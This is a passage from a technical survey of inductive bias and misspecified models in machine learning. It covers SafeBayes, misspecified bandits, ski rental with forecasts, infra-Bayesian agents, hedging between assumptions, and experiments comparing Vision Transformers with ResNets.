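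Their proposed repair, *SafeBayes*, makes the learner respond less strongly to each observation. Before applying Bayes' rule, it raises the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the data to a power η between 0 and 1. If η is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and if η is 0, the data have no effect. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4, so evidence that would normally change the odds by a factor of 1,000 changed them by a factor of about 16.

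SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data in order with each of several values. For each observation, it records the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the weights before that observation. It then keeps the η with the lowest total, so a set of individually poor hypotheses cannot score well by forming a good mixture. The usual Bayesian score, which uses the mixture, picked values of η close to 1 and did not help.

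SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the noise assumption was false, and only slightly worse when it was true. It needed about twice as many points to reach the same accuracy when the assumption was false, which is reasonable because half of the points carried almost no information. Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of the method converges to the best hypothesis, but the proof requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities for an outcome can differ. Models with Gaussian noise have no such limit, so the proof does not cover them, and the evidence for SafeBayes in this setting is experimental.

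### Decisions with a nearly correct model

A small modelling error can hurt an agent that has to find the best of many actions much more than it hurts a forecaster. Suppose each action has *d* numerical features, and the agent assumes that an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. If this is exactly true and there is no noise, the agent can learn all the weights, and so the reward of every action, by trying *d* suitable actions. But suppose even the best weighted sum is wrong by up to ε for some actions.

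Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that such an error can destroy the advantage of having features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a single choice among many actions. A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In the example, each action has a different one of these directions as its features, and one action gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. If the weights equal the winning action's features, the weighted sum is 1 for that action and within ε of 0 for every other. The linear model is therefore nearly correct, but the agent learns almost nothing about which action wins by trying a losing one, so it has to try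 about half of the actions on average, as in the password game.

Lattimore and colleagues derive two limits from this setting. For some sets of features, and with enough actions, an agent that must find an action within δ of the best needs at least

½ exp((*d* − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²)

tries. But for *any* set of features, about 4*d* log log *d* + 16 tries are enough if δ is larger than 2ε(1 + √(2*d*)). The agent chooses its test actions so that no other action's features lie far beyond theirs, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

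Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, the number of features *d* is 1,000 and the modelling error ε is 0.001. About 7,750 tries are then enough to find an action within 0.092 of the best. That possible loss is about 91 times the modelling error, but for some sets of features, getting within 0.002 takes at least 18 trillion tries. With 10 features, the multiplier would be 11 instead of 91. Adding features to make the model more accurate therefore improves this guarantee only if the error falls faster than √*d* grows.

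A forecaster does not face this multiplier. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, the average squared error is of order *d*/*n* + ε², where *n* is the number of examples. The modelling error term, ε², has no factor of *d* because the forecaster's score is an average over cases it did not choose. An agent, by contrast, chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, which may be one of the few where the model is most wrong.

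More experience does not necessarily remove the loss. For an agent that chooses among *k* actions over *n* rounds with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times

√(*dn* log(*nk*)) + ε*n*√*d* log *n*.

When both terms are divided by *n*, the first shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the second does not. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors when there are about as many actions as rounds.

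Du and colleagues' original result is about agents that make *H* decisions in a row. They assume that, for every policy, a weighted sum of *d* features gives the expected future reward of each action to within an error of order √(*H*/*d*). Some of these problems still require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *H*, even if the environment is deterministic and the agent already knows where every action leads, so that only the rewards are unknown. By contrast, they cite a proof that a polynomial number of attempts is enough if the environment is deterministic and the best attainable future rewards are *exactly* linear in the features.

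This does not contradict the positive result of Lattimore and colleagues. Their guarantee multiplies the modelling error by √*d*, so an error of √(*H*/*d*) allows a loss of √*H*. Du and colleagues cap the total reward at 1, so a bound of that size rules nothing out. Good features help when the modelling error is well below 1/√*d*. Lattimore and colleagues extend their guarantee to sequences of decisions, but the agent then needs a simulator that can start from any state, and the loss can also grow with the square of how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that plans about ten steps ahead may lose 100 times as much as one that considers only its next reward.

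### Ski rental with a forecast

Unlike in these linear problems, the designer in the *ski rental problem* chooses how much to trust the model, using a single setting whose benefits and drawbacks are known exactly. Renting skis costs 1 per day and buying them costs *b*. The skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Someone who knew would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least *b* days and rent otherwise.

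Suppose a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*, which always costs less than twice the optimum. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper) adds a forecast of the season's length and assumes nothing about its accuracy. A skier who trusts the forecast completely pays the optimal cost if it is right. But if it wrongly predicts a short season, the skier keeps renting, and there is no limit to how far the cost can exceed the optimum.

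Their solution has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least *b* days, the skier buys on day λ*b*, and otherwise on day *b*/λ, rounding up in both cases. The cost is at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong it is. For skis that cost 100, this gives:

| λ | Buying day, long forecast | Buying day, short forecast | Cost limit if right | Cost limit if wrong |
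|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 × optimum | 11 × optimum |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 × optimum | 3 × optimum |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 × optimum | 2 × optimum |

With λ = 0.1 and a forecast of 150 days, the skier rents for nine days and then buys, for a total of 109. If the season lasts 150 days, the optimal cost is 100. If it ends on day 10, renting throughout would have cost 10, so the skier has paid 10.9 times the optimum. With λ = 1, the rule is the same as it would be without a forecast.

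As the forecast's error grows, the limit on the skier's cost rises gradually towards the worst case. Kumar and colleagues prove that the cost is also at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × OPT) times the optimum, where η now stands for the forecast's error in days and OPT for the optimal cost. If λ is 0.5, the optimal cost is 100 and the forecast is wrong by 10 days, the limit is 1.7 times the optimum.

In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) prove that no fixed rule can do better when skis are expensive, and they credit two earlier papers with the same result. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season, and the skier insists on paying at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right. Renting until day *t* and then buying costs *t* − 1 + *b*, so *t* can be at most λ*b* + 1. If the season then ends on day *t*, renting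 throughout would have cost only *t*, so for large *b* the skier has paid at least about 1 + 1/λ times as much.

Choosing the buying day at random improves the trade-off. With expensive skis and λ = 0.5, the average cost is at most about 1.27 times the optimum if the forecast is right and 2.54 times if it is wrong. Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is also the best possible. So a designer can choose how much to rely on the forecast, but relying on it more to lower the cost when it is right means accepting a higher worst-case cost when it is wrong.

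The best choice of λ depends on how reliable the forecast is, so the proofs do not determine it. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) describes a way to tune λ over many ski seasons while also learning to forecast them. This tuning helps only if the forecasts' past reliability indicates how reliable they will be in the future.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

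Empirical risk minimisation gets close to the best classifier in its class even when the truth lies outside that class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that such guarantees are much harder to obtain for agents and, in reinforcement learning, usually require an impractical amount of data.

AIXI cannot include agents like itself among its hypotheses, and Kosoy and Pathak explain that less powerful learners can have the same problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

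*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, tries to make the assumption easier to satisfy. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a *set* of distributions and leaves open which of them applies at any moment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the designer may only be able to give a range of possibilities for how people will behave.

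The agent rates each action by its lowest expected reward over the set and chooses the action with the highest rating. *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* compares this to assuming that a malevolent deity, Murphy, controls the environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It does so even if the first has been paying more, because nothing it knows implies that this will continue.

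An agent can have many such hypotheses and learn from experience which of them hold. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent chooses a distribution from the set for that action. It measures regret against the reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, which is a lower standard than the best action in hindsight. If the first slot machine happened to pay 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, an agent that always played the second would have no regret, although it would earn 0.3 less per step than if it had played the first. Appel and Kosoy defend the lower standard by citing a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

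Appel and Kosoy prove limits on this kind of regret for general classes of hypotheses. Their main tool is a measure of how much reward an agent may have to give up while it cannot distinguish between hypotheses whose predictions differ by a small amount ε. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough estimation method, its regret over *T* rounds grows as *T* raised to a power below 1. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a growth rate.

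Applying the theory to two cases gives tighter bounds on regret than earlier work did. For hypotheses that place linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes, the bound over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T* and in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to the square of the dimension. For Markov decision processes with sets of possible transitions, the bound also grows roughly as √*T*, while the best earlier one grew as *T*^(2/3). Playing 100 times as many rounds reduces the √*T* bound on average regret per round to a tenth of its value, compared with a little over a fifth for the earlier *T*^(2/3) bound.

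Regret per round vanishes here, unlike in the nearly linear problems, partly because the standard is lower and partly because the designer has stated in advance where the model is incomplete. The designer must still assume that at least one hypothesis is true of the environment. Including the hypothesis that any action may have any outcome would ensure this, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

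Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time with regret of about √*T*, but it requires that the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and that each hypothesis be a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. If the outcomes form a simplex instead (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard. They also give an example in which learning is hard even when the agent has a subroutine that finds the best action for any known hypothesis.

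### Whether worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic

Critics object that sensible people do not plan for the worst. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses what to do today on that basis. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. One of those hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true.

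Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being this cautious. In their experiment, one arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both safe and risky worlds possible without giving them probabilities. The table compares its median regret with that of an ordinary Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

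| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret equals that of choosing the worse arm 99 times, so the agent hardly ever chose the better one. In the mostly risky worlds, it avoided the large losses of the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior.

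A less extreme prior would have given the Bayesian agent much of the same protection, because the large regret in the second row comes from a prior that was confident as well as wrong. The dangerous arm's average reward is −9.3 per pull in a risky world, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's, and 0.7 in a safe world. A Bayesian who knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the dangerous one if the probability of a risky world were above 4%.

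An infra-Bayesian could answer that the designer has no basis for choosing 5% over 1%. But the designer also has to choose which worlds to include in the set, and that choice can affect the agent's behaviour just as much. Suppose the set also included worlds where the lower-paying arm was the dangerous one. That arm's worst average would then be −9.7, below the better-paying arm's −9.3. An agent that had to pick one arm would switch to the better-paying one, even in the worlds where that arm is the dangerous one. If it could choose at random, it would play each arm half the time.

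## Whether hedging between assumptions removes the trade-off

A designer who can't decide between several assumptions can build in all of them, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as data comes in. This often reduces performance very little for a learner that only predicts, but it can reduce performance a lot for an agent that learns only from the results of its own actions. In some problems, no algorithm can avoid that loss.

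### Mixing three assumptions about a sequence

The three learners described earlier each used a majority vote over a list of possible sequences to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. One assumed that the sequence was constant, one assumed that it repeated every 8 steps, and one assumed nothing. A fourth learner can combine their lists by giving the constant class a weight of 1/2 and the other two classes 1/4 each, then dividing each class's weight equally among its members. Each of the two constant sequences then starts with a weight of 1/4, each of the 256 repeating sequences with 1/1,024, and each of the 2ⁿ sequences of length n in the unrestricted class with 1/2ⁿ⁺².

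At every step, the learner predicts the symbol with more weight behind it (0 if there is a tie), then removes the hypotheses that predicted the wrong symbol. As in Solomonoff induction, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes, where *w* is the true hypothesis's starting weight.

For a constant sequence, this limit is 2 mistakes, compared with 1 for the specialist. For a sequence that repeats every 8 steps, it is 10, compared with the specialist's 8. For an arbitrary sequence, it is *n* + 2, and neither this nor the original limit of *n* guarantees anything.

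The mixture makes fewer mistakes than these limits allow. On an endless run of 1s, it errs once, on the opening tie, and then always predicts 1. On a repeating sequence, it can err only on the first eight symbols. By step nine, the one repeating sequence that still fits has a weight of 1/1,024. The last class also has a total weight of 1/1,024 left, but it is split evenly between the two possible next symbols, so the mixture follows the repeating sequence from then on. In the worst case, the mixture makes one mistake on constant sequences and eight on repeating ones, the same as the specialists. It makes four on the alternating sequence that the constant learner failed on.

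Hedging adds few mistakes to the limit here, partly because the limit depends on the logarithm of each class's weight. Splitting the weight equally among a thousand classes adds at most 10 mistakes to the limit for each class, and splitting it among a million adds at most 20. Another reason is that the learner can test every hypothesis against every symbol, whatever it predicted.

How the learner divides the weight also matters. If it pooled the three lists and weighted every entry equally, nearly all the weight would go to the last class, and the limit for a constant sequence would be about *n*. The learner does well because it gives a few sequences large weights. The weights add up to 1, so it can't do this for many sequences. For example, at most 1,024 can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more. The designer no longer has to choose one class, but still has to choose which sequences to favour.

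### Flexible models that prefer simple answers

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends soft biases as a general principle for building intelligent systems. Wilson considers hard biases unnecessary and usually undesirable, because a designer should allow any solution that could describe the data but prefer some to others.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial. In Griffiths's experiment, eighth-degree polynomials fitted to ten points mostly followed the noise. A designer could respond by forbidding high powers of *x*, which is a hard bias, or by penalising them. Wilson's learner minimises its misfit to the data plus a penalty of γʲ*w*ⱼ² for each power *j*, where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ and γ is a number above 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of *x*¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. The learner fits a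 line when the points lie on one, and uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial with 15th-degree polynomials, one ordinary and one penalised, on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others on every problem and with every amount of data.

A designer can soften the constraints in a neural network's architecture in a similar way. A convolutional network is a general network with many connections removed and others forced to share the same values. These constraints build in translation *equivariance*, a guarantee that shifting the input shifts the output to match. The designer can instead start with the general network and penalise both the extra connections and any differences between values that a convolutional network would share. The network can then learn to depart from equivariance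 if the images lack that symmetry.

Making a network larger can also strengthen its preference for simple answers. Wilson reports that large trained networks often compress into smaller files than small ones do. A possible reason is that extra parameters create many more "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters hardly affect the fit. A flat solution has a short description because its parameters don't have to be precise. Wilson concludes that a model can become more flexible and more strongly biased at the same time, although why this happens is still unclear. In the GPT-2 experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, the three model sizes differed noticeably only after training, so at least some of the preference there came from the data.

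Wilson supports the argument with a theorem about errors on new data. Suppose that a learner has *n* independent examples and a countable list of hypotheses, and that *P*(*h*) is the weight of hypothesis *h* before it sees them. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

Like the limit on the mixture's mistakes, this bound depends on the logarithm of 1/*P*(*h*) rather than the number of hypotheses. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a hypothesis that started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can do at most 8.3 percentage points worse on new data than on the examples. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the figure is 26 points. The bound holds even if the truth isn't on the list, but the new data must come from the same source as the examples. Wilson cites a related bound showing that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies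 at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of class. In a textbook example that Wilson discusses, a Bayesian comparison selects a polynomial of intermediate degree, which seems to confirm that a model should be neither too small nor too large. Wilson attributes the result to using the same prior for every coefficient. Under a prior in which higher powers tend to have smaller coefficients, the comparison could have favoured an arbitrarily high degree. A soft bias can also be strong enough to work like a hard one. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the mixture's guarantee allows a million mistakes before that hypothesis dominates.

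### Regret in a very large class

*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) extends this reasoning to networks with far more parameters than training examples. Each setting of the parameters is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the data. The learner predicts with a mixture of all the settings, weighted almost equally at the start. Its regret is its extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

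They count a setting as close to the truth if its relative entropy from the truth is at most ε² bits per symbol. If the close settings have a total prior weight of *w*, the learner's average regret per symbol over *n* symbols is at most

ε² + (1/*n*) log₂(1/*w*).

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture's probability for the data is a sum over all settings. Leaving out the distant settings can only lower that sum, and the remaining sum is *w* times the average probability that the close settings give the data. The factor *w* adds log₂(1/*w*) bits to the regret bound once, and using settings that are only close adds at most ε² bits per symbol. Suppose that one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is within 0.01 bits per symbol of the truth. After 100,000 symbols, the average regret is at most 0.02 bits per symbol, however many settings there are in total.

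The result is useful only if *w* isn't too small. Feder and colleagues argue that simple functions have a large weight in neural networks because many parameter settings produce the same function. For example, if a network multiplies the output of one unit by zero, that unit's other parameters can take any value without changing the predictions. A function that needs few units therefore occupies a large share of the possible settings. In a linear model, all the functions have roughly the same weight, so none is especially easy to learn.

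Equal weights on the parameters thus produce very unequal weights on the functions, and the architecture determines which functions get more weight. Feder and colleagues say that modern architectures already suit naturally occurring data, but their theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem also assumes that the true probabilities are in the class, although they outline how to relax that assumption, and it concerns log loss, which doesn't measure how well an agent acts, as in the dogmatic prior example.

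### Computing cost and missing assumptions

A mixture can need few observations and still take too long to compute. With 2⁴⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, the voting learner makes at most 40 mistakes, but it has to evaluate about a trillion hypotheses before its first prediction. For neural networks, Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the mixture by training several copies of the network with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and averaging their predictions. This method adds random noise to each training step so that it samples parameter settings according to their current weights in the mixture. The theorem covers the full mixture, so its guarantee applies to the averaged predictions only to the extent that the copies represent the mixture well.

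A designer also can't give useful weight to an assumption they never thought of. Suppose a sequence is all 1s except for a 0 at step 100. That 0 refutes every constant and repeating hypothesis in the three-class mixture, so only the last class remains. Its votes tie at every later step, so the learner predicts 0 by default and is wrong each time. The mixture included the true sequence from the start, but with far too little weight to help.

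The repair is easy for anyone who foresees the problem. For a sequence of a million symbols, the class "constant with one exception" has two million hypotheses. Giving it half of the total weight limits the learner to 21 mistakes on such sequences and adds at most one to each of the other limits. But a second corrupted symbol would defeat the new mixture as well. (Infra-Bayesian hypotheses offer some protection because they can leave part of the environment undescribed.)

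### When an agent sees only the results of its own actions

In a bandit problem, the agent sees only the payout of the slot machine it played, so a single observation no longer tests every hypothesis. Hedging can still add little regret, for example when the agent doesn't know whether the machines pay at random, each with its own fixed average, or an opponent sets the payouts. Suppose the agent plays a million rounds on two machines, one of which pays 0.1 more on average. If the payouts are random, the best algorithms have a regret of about 140, ignoring constant factors. Against an opponent, the best possible regret is about 1,400.

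*Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) describes an algorithm that achieves both rates, within constant factors, without knowing which kind of environment it is in or how long it will play. The algorithm estimates how much it would have lost by always playing each machine. It divides each loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that machine, which makes the estimates correct on average. It then plays machines with higher estimated losses less often, but the probability falls slowly, roughly as the inverse square of the estimated loss, so it keeps testing them. Unlike closely related algorithms, it uses the same tuning for both kinds of environment.

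In simulations with random losses averaging close to one half, the algorithm did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method designed for random payouts. Zimmert and Seldin also built an adversarial environment in which Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while their algorithm's grew only logarithmically. Their guarantee is relative to the machine that is best on average. They cite proofs that, under some stricter standards, no algorithm can be optimal in both kinds of environment.

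Hedging sacrifices more performance when the assumptions disagree about how much the agent has to explore. Suppose the agent chooses an oven setting between 0 and 1, and the reward peaks at some unknown setting. If the reward changes smoothly, a few widely spaced tests show roughly where the peak is, but finding a narrow spike takes many tests. *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proves that when the reward at every step counts, no strategy can adapt optimally to unknown smoothness.

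Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, calculated how much performance is lost by hedging. At a distance *d* from the best setting, the reward is lower by at most a constant times *d*^α. If α is 2, the peak can be rounded like a parabola; if α is 1, it can have straight sides; and if α is 1/2, it can be a sharp spike. A designer who knows α can achieve a regret of about *T*^((α+1)/(2α+1)) over *T* steps. A designer who doesn't know α can use Hadiji's algorithm, which has a parameter *m* and changes the exponent to the larger of *m* and 1 − *m*α/(α + 1). The table shows the resulting regret over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

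| | Spike (α = 1/2) | Straight sides (α = 1) | Rounded peak (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α known | 31,600 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| α unknown, *m* = 3/4 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| α unknown, *m* = 2/3 | 46,400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| α unknown, *m* = 3/5 | 63,100 | 15,800 | 4,000 |

Each choice of *m* matches the specialist for one shape and does worse for the others. Hadiji proves that no algorithm can improve on the growth rates of one of these choices for some shapes without doing worse for others. To keep regret low on rounded peaks, an agent can't spend many steps on settings that look poor, so it may miss a spike among them. Guessing α is risky because a guess that is too low gives the agent only the weaker guarantee for that lower value, and a guess that is too high may leave it with no guarantee.

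The performance lost to hedging nearly disappears if only the agent's final choice counts, because exploring then carries no penalty. The loss can also disappear if the designer knows the highest attainable reward. An agent that has found a reward of 0.7 and knows that 0.9 is possible has a reason to keep looking.

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, found a similar loss in problems where the agent sees a case before it acts, as a doctor sees a patient before choosing a treatment. A policy assigns an action to every case. The designer has a small class of policies inside a large one and wants the agent to lose reward by searching the large class only if the best policy isn't in the small one. An agent can do this if it sees what every action would have earned, but they proved that it can't if it sees only the result of its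 own action, even if the rewards are random.

In a version of their example, a safe action always loses 0.475. Each time, one of two risky actions loses 0 and the other loses 1, so trying either reveals both results. The small class contains only the policy "always play safe". The large class adds many policies that use the case to choose between the risky actions. Either all of these lose 0.5 on average, or one of them loses only 0.45.

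An agent learns nothing about which assumption is true by playing safe. If there is no good policy, the agent loses 0.025 on average with each test, and if there is one, it loses 0.025 with each safe step compared with using that policy. Marinov and Zimmert show that finding out whether a good policy exists takes about as many tests as identifying it, and that the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

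Suppose this logarithm is 100. Ignoring constants, an algorithm built for the large class has a regret of about 10√*T*. An agent that limits its regret to √*T* when playing safe is best must accept as much as 100√*T* when a risky policy is best. To limit its regret to 10√*T* in the second case, it must accept about 10√*T* in the first, so it gains nothing from the small class. This calculation applies to agents that pick a policy without looking at the current case. Marinov and Zimmert also prove that no agent of any kind can achieve the guarantee that earlier researchers hoped for.

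### Attempts at a general law

Some researchers have looked for a law that would cover every learner. Montañez, Bashir and Lauw, in *Trading Bias for Expressivity in Artificial Learning?*, consider an algorithm that selects an answer from a finite set Ω, some of whose members form a fixed target. They define its *bias* as the probability that it hits the target, averaged over the datasets it might receive, minus the probability that a random guess would. Its *expressivity* *H* is the entropy of its answers over all those datasets, which is highest when it gives every answer equally often. They prove that

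*H* ≤ log₂|Ω| − 2 × bias².

With 1,024 possible answers, an algorithm that gives each equally often has no bias and the maximum expressivity of 10 bits. If it always gives one of 16 target answers, its expressivity is at most about 8.1 bits by this formula, and at most 4 bits by a tighter bound in the same paper. Montañez and colleagues conclude that a maximally flexible algorithm can do no better than random guessing.

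That conclusion holds only for a target that stays the same whatever the data. If a learner assumes that a sequence repeats every 8 steps, and all 256 such sequences are equally likely, the first eight symbols tell it which sequence is the right one. Across all the datasets, it gives each of the 256 answers equally often, so it has the highest possible expressivity and no bias towards any particular answer. It is still right every time, because its answer changes with the data as the correct answer does. The theorem therefore limits how often an algorithm whose answers vary widely can give answers from one fixed set. It doesn't show that a learner with a large hypothesis class must perform badly.

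Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a law for AI systems. The *certainty* *C* of a system is 1 minus its error probability on the input where it is most likely to fail. Its *scope* *S* is the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs. The conjecture is that a single constant *k*, between 0 and 1, satisfies

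*C* × *S* ≤ *k*

for every "sufficiently expressive" system, a phrase that Floridi doesn't define formally. The inequality was meant to explain why a calculator can be flawless within narrow limits while a language model that handles almost any text can't be.

However, Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of breadth. "All texts of up to a million characters" is a very short description of a very broad set. A random selection of half those texts is narrower, but its shortest description is enormous. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025) raised a different objection, that no program can compute the scope of a system in general, and said that nobody could prove or disprove the inequality. The later *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproved it.

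The disproof covers two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity, because the conjecture doesn't specify which it uses. In one version, no valid program can be the beginning of another. This rules out the empty program, which is the beginning of every program, so every description takes at least one bit. The scope of any system is then at least 2, and any system with a certainty of 1/2 or more violates the inequality, including a flawless calculator for single digits.

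To refute the other version, Immediato takes a finite set of outputs whose description can be as long as one likes, chooses any rule that assigns an output to each input, and defines a machine that follows the rule exactly. The machine's certainty is 1 and its scope has no upper limit. The same construction would refute the conjecture for any value of *k* above 1.

The disproof refutes the claim that one constant limits the product for all systems under Floridi's published definitions. It assumes that "sufficiently expressive" systems include machines with finitely many inputs and outputs. Immediato argues that excluding these would also exclude the examples that motivated the conjecture. The disproof doesn't refute the weaker idea that reliability is harder to guarantee as a system's task becomes broader, and Floridi had already suspected that the trade-off was an empirical regularity. The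 machine in the second counterexample is correct by definition because its rule already contains the right answer to every input, so it doesn't help a designer who lacks those answers and needs a machine that can learn them.

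## Experiments that vary what is built into a machine learner

A proof can show that a learner needs some assumption, but not how much a particular assumption helps on real data. To measure that, researchers can build the assumption into one of two learners, train both on the same task, and compare their errors. They usually repeat the comparison with more data or computing power, because the learner without the assumption may then learn from the data what was built into the other.

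### Convolution and the Vision Transformer

For most of the 2010s, the best image recognition systems were convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. A network that has learned to detect an eye in one corner of an image therefore doesn't have to learn to detect one again in the other corners.

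In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this structure. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and feeds them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Every layer can combine information from any two squares, however far apart. Each square has a position marker, but at the start of training the markers don't indicate which squares are neighbours.

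They trained the network on three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1.3 million), the larger ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's private JFT collection (303 million). They then trained it further and tested it on ImageNet. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, had done the same with a large ResNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each network classified correctly.

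| Images in first stage of training | ResNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 81.3 | 76.5 |
| 14 million | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| About 300 million | 87.5 | 87.8 |

The transformer's first score comes from a slightly simpler procedure than its other two. On the larger collections, that procedure lowered its score by less than one point, so the procedure can't explain a gap of nearly five points. With 1.3 million images, this transformer also did worse than a smaller one, which scored 77.9%.

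When trained on 300 million images, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but the transformer needed only about a fifteenth of the processor time. In a more closely controlled comparison on JFT, a ResNet scored 82.1% and a transformer 84.4% after about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of JFT, so that only the number of images changed. A small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million.

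The transformer had learned some of what convolution assumes. After training, neighbouring squares had similar position markers, and the markers reflected the rows and columns of the image. Some parts of the early layers combined only nearby squares. Building the two-dimensional layout into the markers from the start did not improve accuracy. In a test with five labelled examples per category, the transformer scored 64.0% with two-dimensional markers, 64.2% with markers that only numbered the squares, and 61.4% with none. Putting a convolutional network in front of the transformer helped small models, but the largest model compared this way scored 87.12% with or without it.

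Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Later work supports a narrower claim, partly because the number of images a transformer needs to catch up with a convolutional network is not fixed. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, found that longer training, altered copies of the images and penalties against overfitting could together match the effect of ten times as much data. Restoring some of convolution's structure also helps. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining distant squares. The hybrid scored 88.56%, against 88.55% for the largest Vision Transformer, which had trained on 23 times as many images. *IBiT* (2025) reports that learnable masks that imitate convolution also make transformers much more accurate on small datasets.

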